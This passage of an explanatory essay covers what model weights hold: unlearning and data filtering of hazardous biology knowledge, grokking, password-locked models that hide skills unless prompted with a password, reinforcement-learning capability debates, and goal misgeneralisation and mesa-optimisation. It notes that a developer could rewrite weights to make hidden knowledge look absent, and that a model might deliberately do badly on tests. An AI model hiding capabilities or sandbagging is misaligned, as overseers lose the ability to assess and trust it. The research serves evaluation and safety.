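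Some of the recovery evidence survives these objections. In work by Łucki and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues themselves cite, an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions, down from 64.4% before unlearning. Fine-tuning it on only five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%. The model can hardly have learned that much biology from five examples, even if they taught it how to take the test.

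### Leaving the data out

If knowledge is hard to remove after training, developers can try to keep it out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they removed documents containing biology terms linked to dangerous research. Their strong filter, a word list, removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which restored some of the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

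The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions when they rated each answer separately, and they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on text about the missing subject. Unlike the fine-tuning in Deeb and Roger's test, this supplies the knowledge, so the result of interest is how much fine-tuning the model needs. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

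They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which supplied none of the missing biology. The filtered models gained nothing from this training, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts internal representations in much the same way as RMU. Circuit breaking had apparently masked knowledge that the filtered models didn't have.

Filtered models lacked the knowledge but could still use it, answering well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage together. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much for anyone who can already do 100, though good training material may be hard to get. Their models were small, weaker than comparable public models, and tested only with multiple-choice questions.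 Filtering also seems not to work for general tendencies such as producing toxic language, which many kinds of text can teach.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing whole documents can also discard a lot of good data, because unwanted tokens often occur in otherwise harmless documents. *DETER* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens gives a better balance between what a model loses and what it keeps, and that the method is more effective with larger models.

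### Copying only the behaviour

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's weights can retain knowledge that its outputs no longer show. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were practically indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs on such text, the bilingual model had forgotten its Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference model did.

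They also trained a third model, from random weights, to imitate the same reference model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model did. The result was the same in a second experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. So even perfect suppression can leave something in the weights that makes relearning easier, and training a fresh network to copy the behaviour does not transfer it.

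Developers usually have no reference model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues tried copying from unlearned models instead. The copies took much longer to relearn the removed knowledge than the unlearned models did, and in some cases nearly as long as a model trained on filtered data. This makes sense if the unlearned model's outputs no longer show the knowledge, because the copy learns only from those outputs. Copying worked less well when the unlearned model still gave some of the unwanted answers or had lost too much of what it was meant to keep.

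But training a fresh network takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried only partly scrambling the unlearned model's weights, then training it to recover the behaviour it had before scrambling. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of filtered training with 60–80% of the compute, and the developers had to label only 0.01% of the data. The results were less impressive for Gemma 2 2B, a real model from Google, on WMDP. Relearning slowed down, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they trained it too little after scrambling, on a dataset only 0.015% as large as the original.

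### What "removed" can mean

Deeb and Roger mainly object that relearning time has no baseline, because nobody can say how many steps would be suspiciously few. A reference model that never had the item provides one. We could then say that a developer has removed the item if the unlearned model needs at least as many steps to learn it as the reference model does. The bilingual model fails this standard and its freshly trained counterpart roughly meets it, although both gave the same outputs.

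*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the amount of training needed to relearn a task also depends on something other than stored knowledge. One example is a model that multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, and should learn to return the input unchanged. With the weights (0, 1) or (0, 0), it returns 0 for every input and has no information about the task. One step of gradient descent takes (0, 1) to (1, 1), which is correct. But gradient descent never moves the weights from (0, 0), because changing either one has no effect on the output while the other is zero.

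Larger models can also perform the same computation with different weights. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' models without changing what the models output, then fine-tuned them on WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps. These are the averages over three runs:

| Model | Accuracy on the questions used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
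| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance once this is taken into account, but their figures don't quite support that. They compare a filtered model rewritten to learn faster with an unfiltered one as released, and a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. The unfiltered model was still six points ahead on questions that the fine-tuning did not supply, though with three runs that could be chance. Also, 293 steps is a small fraction of the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues used.

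The last row of the table is more worrying for anyone who relies on retraining tests. That model had trained on all the biology, yet it did worse on the other questions than the filtered model as released. A developer could rewrite a model this way to make hidden knowledge look absent. Slow relearning is also already a goal in itself. *DETER* describes an attempt to make a model harder to teach a subject by repeatedly suppressing that subject during the original training.

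Information can remain even when relearning is no easier. Suppose training on the answer to a yes-or-no question moves one weight from 0 to 0.1 for yes or to −0.1 for no, and each later training example shrinks the weight by 10%. After 100 more examples, the weight is about 0.0000027 away from zero. Relearning the answer takes practically as long as learning it from zero, but anyone can still read it from the weight's sign. Deeb and Roger's definition correctly counts the information as still present, which could matter a good deal if the question is whether somebody has a certain illness.

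So the effort needed for relearning is a better standard for dangerous knowledge than for private facts. The main worry with dangerous knowledge is that someone will restore a model's ability to help, whereas someone might read a private fact from the weights. Dangerous knowledge can reasonably be called "removed" if relearning it takes at least as much effort as it would for a reference model, when testers use the most efficient method they can find for each. A better method may later overturn that finding. Developers of the largest models will usually not have trained a reference model, so they can report only which recovery attempts failed.

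## Skills: having an ability without showing it

People worry about dangerous knowledge in a model mainly because of what the model could do with it, such as plan an experiment or find a flaw in a program. A list of facts may not capture such a skill, but researchers have found a complete skill in the weights of one small network.

### An algorithm in the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all its training sums right but still failed on most of the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers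 call this late jump *grokking*.

The network adds by turning the numbers into angles:

1. For each input *a*, it looks up cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and *k* is a whole number. These two values give the position of a clock hand that has moved *k* marks forward *a* times.
2. It combines the two inputs with the identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

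sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

With *k* = 14, the input 100 moves the hand 1,400 marks, which is twelve full turns and 44 marks. The input 50 moves it six full turns and 22 marks, so together they leave it at mark 66. The answer 37 also leads to mark 66, after four full turns. Full turns don't change the hand's position, so multiples of 113 don't affect the result.

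The wrong answer 45 leads to mark 65, which gives a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the 1 for the correct answer, 37. The network therefore adds up the results for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 only about 1.4.

When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, but removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. They could also read the cosines and sines from the activations using only multiplication and addition. So the objection that a complicated enough map can match any algorithm to a network is weak here.

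The network gives correct answers to thousands of sums that were not in its training data, which a table of memorised answers could not do. It could probably still hold a table of all 12,769 sums, since that takes about 87,000 bits and the network has over 200,000 weights.

For part of its training, the network contained both the memorised answers and the general algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found that it first memorised the training sums, then gradually formed the algorithm, and finally lost the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in the last phase, when the algorithm was already in place. Keeping only the five frequencies gave better results well before the jump, so the network had much of the skill before this was visible in its answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) suggests that only these two mechanisms matter much for the network's error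 on this task.

We can't define the skill by this algorithm, though. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could produce quite different mechanisms for the same sums. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method again in a model that generates its answers as images. Nobody has a comparable description of the algorithm for a skill like programming, so we need a definition that doesn't depend on one.

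### Would it succeed if it tried?

The best-known philosophical definition of ability is the conditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives it roughly as follows: someone has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. A sleeping pianist can play the piano in this sense. Both directions of the definition have counterexamples.

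Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets while having a pathological aversion to them. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to, so he lacks the ability even though the conditional is true. A good golfer who misses an easy putt is the opposite case, because she tried and failed but presumably had the ability. Romy Jaster handles such cases by requiring success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to succeed.

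Other philosophers treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying. Dispositions run into similar problems when something masks them, like the foam around the glass. C. B. Martin described another obstacle, now called a fink, which removes the disposition at the moment of the test. In David Lewis's version, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and makes it sturdy whenever somebody is about to strike it. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* explains that Martin's cases are counterexamples to the conditional in both directions. A sorcerer could also make a sturdy glass fragile just before the blow, so that it would break although it was not fragile before. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that dispositional accounts inherit some of the conditional analysis's problems and add others.

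The reverse fink is the main danger in a retraining test. If the retraining teaches the skill, the model passes because of the test.

Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be part of the object itself. If something in a glass's own structure would always keep it from breaking, perhaps the glass isn't fragile. By the same reasoning, a model whose training makes it refuse every request for malware would lack the ability to write malware, since the refusal is in its weights. This is plausible if nobody could remove the refusal without rebuilding the model, but much less plausible if a tiny change to the weights would remove it.

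### What trying means for a model

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) adapts the conditional analysis without assuming that models have a will. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They use "trying" as shorthand for producing output that is best explained as directed at the task. The conditions include the prompt and the way the program picks tokens.

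They suggest a test for this. Suppose we ask a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the answer is directed at addition, it should change when we replace 23 with 24, and stay the same when we ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. If we tell the model in the prompt to answer 57 to every question, it still gets 23 + 34 right, but it also answers 57 when asked for 24 + 34, so its answer was not directed at addition. If we tell it to give a random number between 50 and 60, it may answer 57 by chance, but the answer will probably change when we replace the plus sign with a word.

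The test can also expose shortcuts. The language model BERT scored well on a benchmark that asks whether one statement follows from others. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises, could explain much of its score. BERT did worse on examples built to make those rules fail.

On this account, training and prompting can separately change how often a model tries a task and how likely it is to succeed when it tries. Asking a model to reason step by step raises its chance of success, while training it to refuse harmful requests mostly lowers how often it tries. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a refusing model usually keeps the ability. A model also keeps the general ability if a perfect filter stops its answers from reaching users, much as a tennis player without a racquet still has the general ability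 to serve, but it can't do the task in the particular product that uses the filter.

Perfect refusal training is a harder case for them because, as in Lehrer's example of the sweets, the model might succeed if it tried, but nothing could make it try. They offer an amendment from the philosophical literature, which requires that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. For a language model, they measure how available an action is by the probability of the outputs that would carry it out, which makes ability partly a matter of degree.

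A model can also pass the test for trying when its answers are wrong. If its sums are always one too high, it is responding to the numbers and ignoring the wording, as a model that is bad at addition might. It still has the ability if it adds correctly under other conditions, but a tester who hasn't found those conditions would conclude that it tried and failed.

### Skills behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that hide skills in this way. They fine-tuned each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For instance, a 7-billion-weight programming model wrote code like that of the 1-billion-weight Pythia unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the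 password. Because they had hidden it themselves, they knew how well the model could do.

The tests covered programming, maths, finding errors in code, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. The fine-tuned models remained much worse at finding errors in code than they were with the password.

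Demonstrations from one subject could also unlock others, in some cases even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations of a kind of problem that was not in the locking data were not very effective. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's own answers, and scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Bad answers are unlikely to have taught the models to do better, so this training probably just disturbed the lock.

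The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. This is a problem when a model is better than its testers, because the testers may have no demonstrations as good as its hidden skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more probable. In one version, they ran 50 rounds, each time collecting 640 attempts and fine-tuning on the best 64. This usually recovered most of the skill in programming and finding errors. It worked less well for maths, because the 1-billion-weight Pythia is very bad at maths and a model imitating it produced few successful attempts to reward. It failed completely on a model locked to produce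 random tokens.

These models may have been unusually easy to unlock. The researchers had trained them to be good at the same tasks they later hid, and a skill that a model learned incidentally might be harder to bring out. The lock also came from fine-tuning. When the researchers locked small models from the start of training instead, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. They also did not study a developer who wants to defeat the test. They mention "self-destructing" models, which are designed to resist fine-tuning for harmful purposes. If fine-tuning destroyed the skill that a tester was looking for, that would be a real example of a fink.

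### A thin layer over old skills

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside fine-tuned models for the obstacle that keeps an ability from showing. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get those answers right by counting the *a*s as before and adding one.

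That seems to be roughly what the models learned. After fine-tuning with small changes to the weights at each step, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a* and lowered performance on the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the activations. Jain and colleagues call the added part a "wrapper", which here was a removable mask inside the weights. Fine-tuning with larger steps could change the old skill more substantially.

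They then retrained the models to count *a*. When the original training had included plenty of *b*s, the old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the add-one case it took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a control model that had learned only to count *b*. That difference is fairly small, so the neurons are better evidence than the retraining speed in the add-one case.

A second experiment used small language models that write children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned several to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control had never trained on stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model, for the control and one of six fine-tuned models. I chose this model because it starts at the same level as the control.

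| Steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of about 16 stories. The gap after 30 steps could therefore be partly chance. The prediction errors are more convincing because within 30 to 300 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned models' error fell to a level that the control never reached.

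### One example, a thousand examples or a calculator

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a skill if some "reasonable" prompt, one that does not itself supply the skill, makes it perform well. Telling a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. Many prompts fall between these two, and whether one is reasonable depends on how much of the skill it could contain.

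Suppose a model writes working programs only after seeing one example. A page of code is too short to teach programming, so the example must have brought out a skill the model already had. But one example can teach a small skill completely. If the task is to move every letter three places along the alphabet, a single encoded sentence may be enough for a model that has never seen the cipher.

A thousand examples of 300 tokens each, at 3.32 bits per token, hold about a million bits. That is enough to teach a model a good deal, so we can't tell from size alone whether it already had the skill. We also need a control like the one in the story experiment, a model that gets the same training but starts without the skill. Multiple-choice answers hold much less information. The 512 answers in the MMLU experiment come to at most 1,024 bits, too few to contain the answers to the roughly 3,000 questions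 in the test set.

Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the old one. The evidence is stronger when the fine-tuning took very little computing power, and they suggest using that amount to measure how hard a skill is to bring out. But success with so little computing power could also mean that the model learns quickly, just as a gifted student can pick up a card game in ten minutes without having known it before. The control therefore has to learn about as well as the model under test.

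When a model uses a calculator, the calculator does the multiplication, while the model's weights supply the skill of noticing when to multiply, entering the right numbers and using the result. We could check this by secretly replacing the calculator with a faulty one. If the model's answers become wrong in the same way, the multiplication was coming from the calculator. This distinction may not matter to someone worried about misuse, because the model and the calculator together can multiply either way. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what people can do with it. For example, an inexperienced programmer might be able to create malware with a model that could not create it alone.

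### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

The distinction between teaching a skill and bringing out an existing one is also central to a dispute about how developers train models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer to a maths problem or runs its code against tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. Since nobody shows the model a worked solution, it is unclear whether it learns new ways of reasoning or uses its existing ones more reliably.

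Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score within 256 attempts.

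An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

After training, the model is far better at A but can no longer do B at all. Yue and colleagues found something similar on a set of competition problems, where the trained model solved almost none that the base model could not. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They conclude that this kind of training does not add reasoning skills. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the score however many attempts the model was allowed.

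### When success is luck

The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts follows the same formula as for extracting text, so with enough attempts even random guessing is likely to succeed. One of the benchmarks is the American competition AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guesser is right 0.1% of the time on one attempt, 23% within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Choosing the right attempt out of 256 supplies 8 bits of information, and the answer contains only about 10, so most of the answer could come from the checker.

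Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given unlimited attempts, it would eventually solve any problem whose solution can be written in tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it would write a particular 100-token solution about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. That success would be due to chance, so it shouldn't count as an ability.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge the problem and checked some of the reasoning by hand. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. So luck doesn't explain most of the base models' success, although the hand checks covered few problems.

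### The replies and the evidence of 2026

A falling pass@256 shows that the trained model has become less varied, but it could have gained some skills while losing others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model could not solve at the start of training and found that some became solvable. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's score on difficult benchmarks.

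It is hard to show by sampling that a problem is "out of reach", though. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and one that it solves once in 100 has a 92% chance of going unsolved in eight. Some of these problems may therefore have been solvable all along, if only rarely. The difference between rarely and never matters because, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a broad family of these methods has nothing to reward and can make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues ran into the same limit with the model locked to produce random tokens.

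Developers can get around this limit with guidance from a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, added teacher guidance for those problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. In three model families, scores rose both when models had one attempt at each problem and when they had 256. This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves, but the new ability may have come from the guidance, as in distillation.

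Studies of the models' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in training and clear by the end, and interprets this as evidence that training built something new. The features might instead have been present from the start but too weak to detect. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reports that training changed the model's final choice of output but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be true, since a model can gain some new features and still represent its arithmetic errors as before.

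Part of the dispute is about how reliably a model must solve a task before that counts as a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability of success, one so low that success is practically impossible and a higher one above which the model solves the task reliably. Only tasks above the higher threshold count as capabilities, which excludes lucky guesses. The paper argues that reinforcement learning can build new skills, in this sense, out of simpler ones.

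Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 21% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but nobody testing it would have seen it solve the whole problem. By the standards of Jaster and of Harding and Sharadin, the base model lacks the ability to solve such problems, and training adds at least the beginnings of that ability. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether much more training than they studied would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

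Instead of choosing a threshold, we can count the bits a tester would have to supply. A solution that turns up once in 256 attempts needs 8 bits, the 30-step solution needs 22, and UNIFORM's solution needs about 1,560. Whether 8 bits are easy to supply depends on the user. Someone with a set of tests for a program can run 256 attempts and keep the one that passes, so the base model is nearly as useful to them as the trained one. But a user who can't tell a correct proof from a wrong one gets little from 256 attempts and a great deal from a model that is usually right the first time.

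## Goals: whether aims and values are stored in weights

We can know what a model is able to do without knowing what it tries to do. A model that is good at finding flaws in programs could repair them or exploit them, and its developers would like to know which it will do before they release it. A goal can't be compared with an original text or judged true or false, so people need some other standard for deciding whether a model has one.

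If a goal is an outcome that behaviour is organised to bring about, two other things are easy to mistake for one. A model may *represent* an outcome without pursuing it. For example, a probe may detect "checkmate" in the activations of a model that is summarising someone else's game. A model may also have a *disposition* that serves no particular end, such as always opening with the king's pawn.

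### Three accounts of what a goal is

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) looks for goals in a system's internal structure. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Training is an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights for ones that give low error. Most trained image classifiers are probably more like the bottle cap, but training could also produce a network that does its own searching. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective a *mesa-objective*.

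Developers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to score well in training. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who may decide not to have children. On this account, the weights contain a goal if they encode both a search and the objective that guides it. They admit that it is unclear whether coherent goals require search at all.

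Daniel Dennett's account, which rests on reliable prediction, works for goals as well as beliefs and doesn't require any particular machinery. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and can move one way or the other. If it wants the cheese, then moves towards the cheese should be more probable:

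p_goal(move) ∝ e^(β·U)

Here *U* is 1 if the move leads to the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and β reflects how competently the mouse pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues choose the β that fits best and compare the resulting predictions with random guessing:

goal-directedness = average of [log₂ p_goal(move) − log₂ p_random(move)]

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is 0.69, which predicts exactly that rate. Encoding a move then takes 0.72 bits on average instead of 1, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give scores of 0.19 and 0.69.) The measure for memorised text used the same subtraction, but here the reference model is a mouse that moves at random.

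The score depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any program that always gives the same output for the same input gets the top score for the "goal" of producing exactly those outputs. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues expect to learn little from measuring a language model against its own text. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both their definition and attempts to find goals in a model's internals, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That conclusion seems too strong. Measuring usable information also requires the observer to choose which decoders to permit, but once they have chosen, the answer no longer depends on their opinion.

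A third account treats aims as belonging to the characters a model plays. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, has argued that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. Its training text contains the words of good people, swindlers and fictional robots, and the model can continue any of them. On this view, a chatbot's threat expresses the aims of its character, just as an actor playing Macbeth expresses a desire for the Scottish throne without having it. The weights would then hold the ability to play many characters and a tendency to play some more than others. This is only partly reassuring, because a model playing a villain can still delete a company's files if it has access to them.

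### Two goals that fit the same training data

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door of a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things:

| Where the agent ends up | Score if the goal is a door | Score if the goal is something red |
|---|---|---|
| Training maze, red door | 1 | 1 |
| Training maze, dead end | 0 | 0 |
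| New maze, blue door | 1 | 0 |
| New maze, red ball | 0 | 1 |

The two goals, reaching doors and reaching red things, earn the same reward in every training maze, so the reward can't favour either. If an agent with either goal would reach the red door 95% of the time, then watching it in 10,000 training mazes gives an observer 0 bits of evidence about which goal it has. Suppose the agent is then put in a new maze with a blue door and a red ball, where it would go to the object that matches its goal 95% of the time and to the other object 5% of the time. If it goes to the ball, the odds shift by 19 to 1 towards red things, which is about 4.2 bits of evidence from one maze.

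Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on real networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from what this kind of network learns most easily.

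Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but uses them for something its developers did not intend.

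Success rates can hide this. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from the first agent having learned to avoid monsters and lava.

The problem became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Developers who know what to vary in the training data can therefore rule out a wrong goal.

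It is harder to say which goal the agent had learned instead. It might have been running to the right or looking for the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which fits a goal of running right. But the critic, the part of its network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall. So two parts of the trained network seem to have been directed at different goals, neither of which was the coin.

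The experiment shows a disposition to run right, which counts as a goal on Dennett's account because the agent jumps and dodges as needed to keep going. Langosco and colleagues say they have not demonstrated mesa-optimisation, so whether the agent has a goal on Hubinger and colleagues' account remains open. A level in which the only way right starts with a long detour left might help answer that question. An agent that searches for ways to get to the right could find the detour, while one that only has a habit of running right would get stuck.

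### Why more observation is not enough

Moving the coin separated two goals, but observation can never separate all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which describes what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what it wants into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. At least three pairs of *p* and *R* fit a strong chess program:

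- It wants to win and picks good moves.
- It wants to lose and always picks the worst possible move for that purpose.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

All three predict the same move in every position, so no one could tell them apart even with a complete record of what the program would do. The paper proves that any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

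Choosing the simplest pair of a goal and a way of pursuing it may not pick out the sensible one. Counting bits ruled out a "goal" that lists the moves of a game one by one, but it doesn't rule out the goal of doing whatever the program does, because describing that goal takes hardly more bits than the program itself. Wanting to lose and being perfectly bad at it is also simple to describe, since it adds little more than two minus signs to the description of wanting to win and being good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that strange pairs like these are among the simplest, while a sensible description of a person is longer because it has to include the person's typical mistakes. Their argument depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible description is the shortest, but they would already have to know which description is sensible.

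An observer therefore has to assume something about how the agent goes wrong. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree. It is safe to assume that a chess program isn't trying to lose. The assumption matters more when a language model writes a program with a security hole, because the model may be trying to help but be bad at security, or it may have the skill to avoid the hole and be trying to do harm. Asking it to find the same kind of hole in someone else's program would help test its skill, though it might deliberately do badly on that too.

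Researchers can answer part of the question by looking inside the model. They can investigate whether it compares possible moves or follows a routine, because that depends on what it computes. It hardly matters whether a program maximises a number called "reward" or minimises the same number with its sign reversed and calls it "penalty".

### A plan inside a game-playing network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. One wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no built-in model of the game, but it played as if it planned ahead, and it played better when given extra time before its first move. A large stock of habits might have produced the same behaviour.

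The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 weights and read only the activations for that square. The probes predicted future pushes far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network had already done most of the computation needed for the predictions. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the routes became more accurate.

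They then changed the agent's plans in levels they had built with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They used the probes' weights to alter the activations so that the short route was marked as unused and the start of the long route as planned. The table shows how often this made the agent solve the level by the long route, and how often random changes of similar size did. Each figure comes from 200 levels, averaged over five probes.

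| What was rerouted, and where | Probe's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, first layer | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent, last layer | 98.8% | 27.8% |
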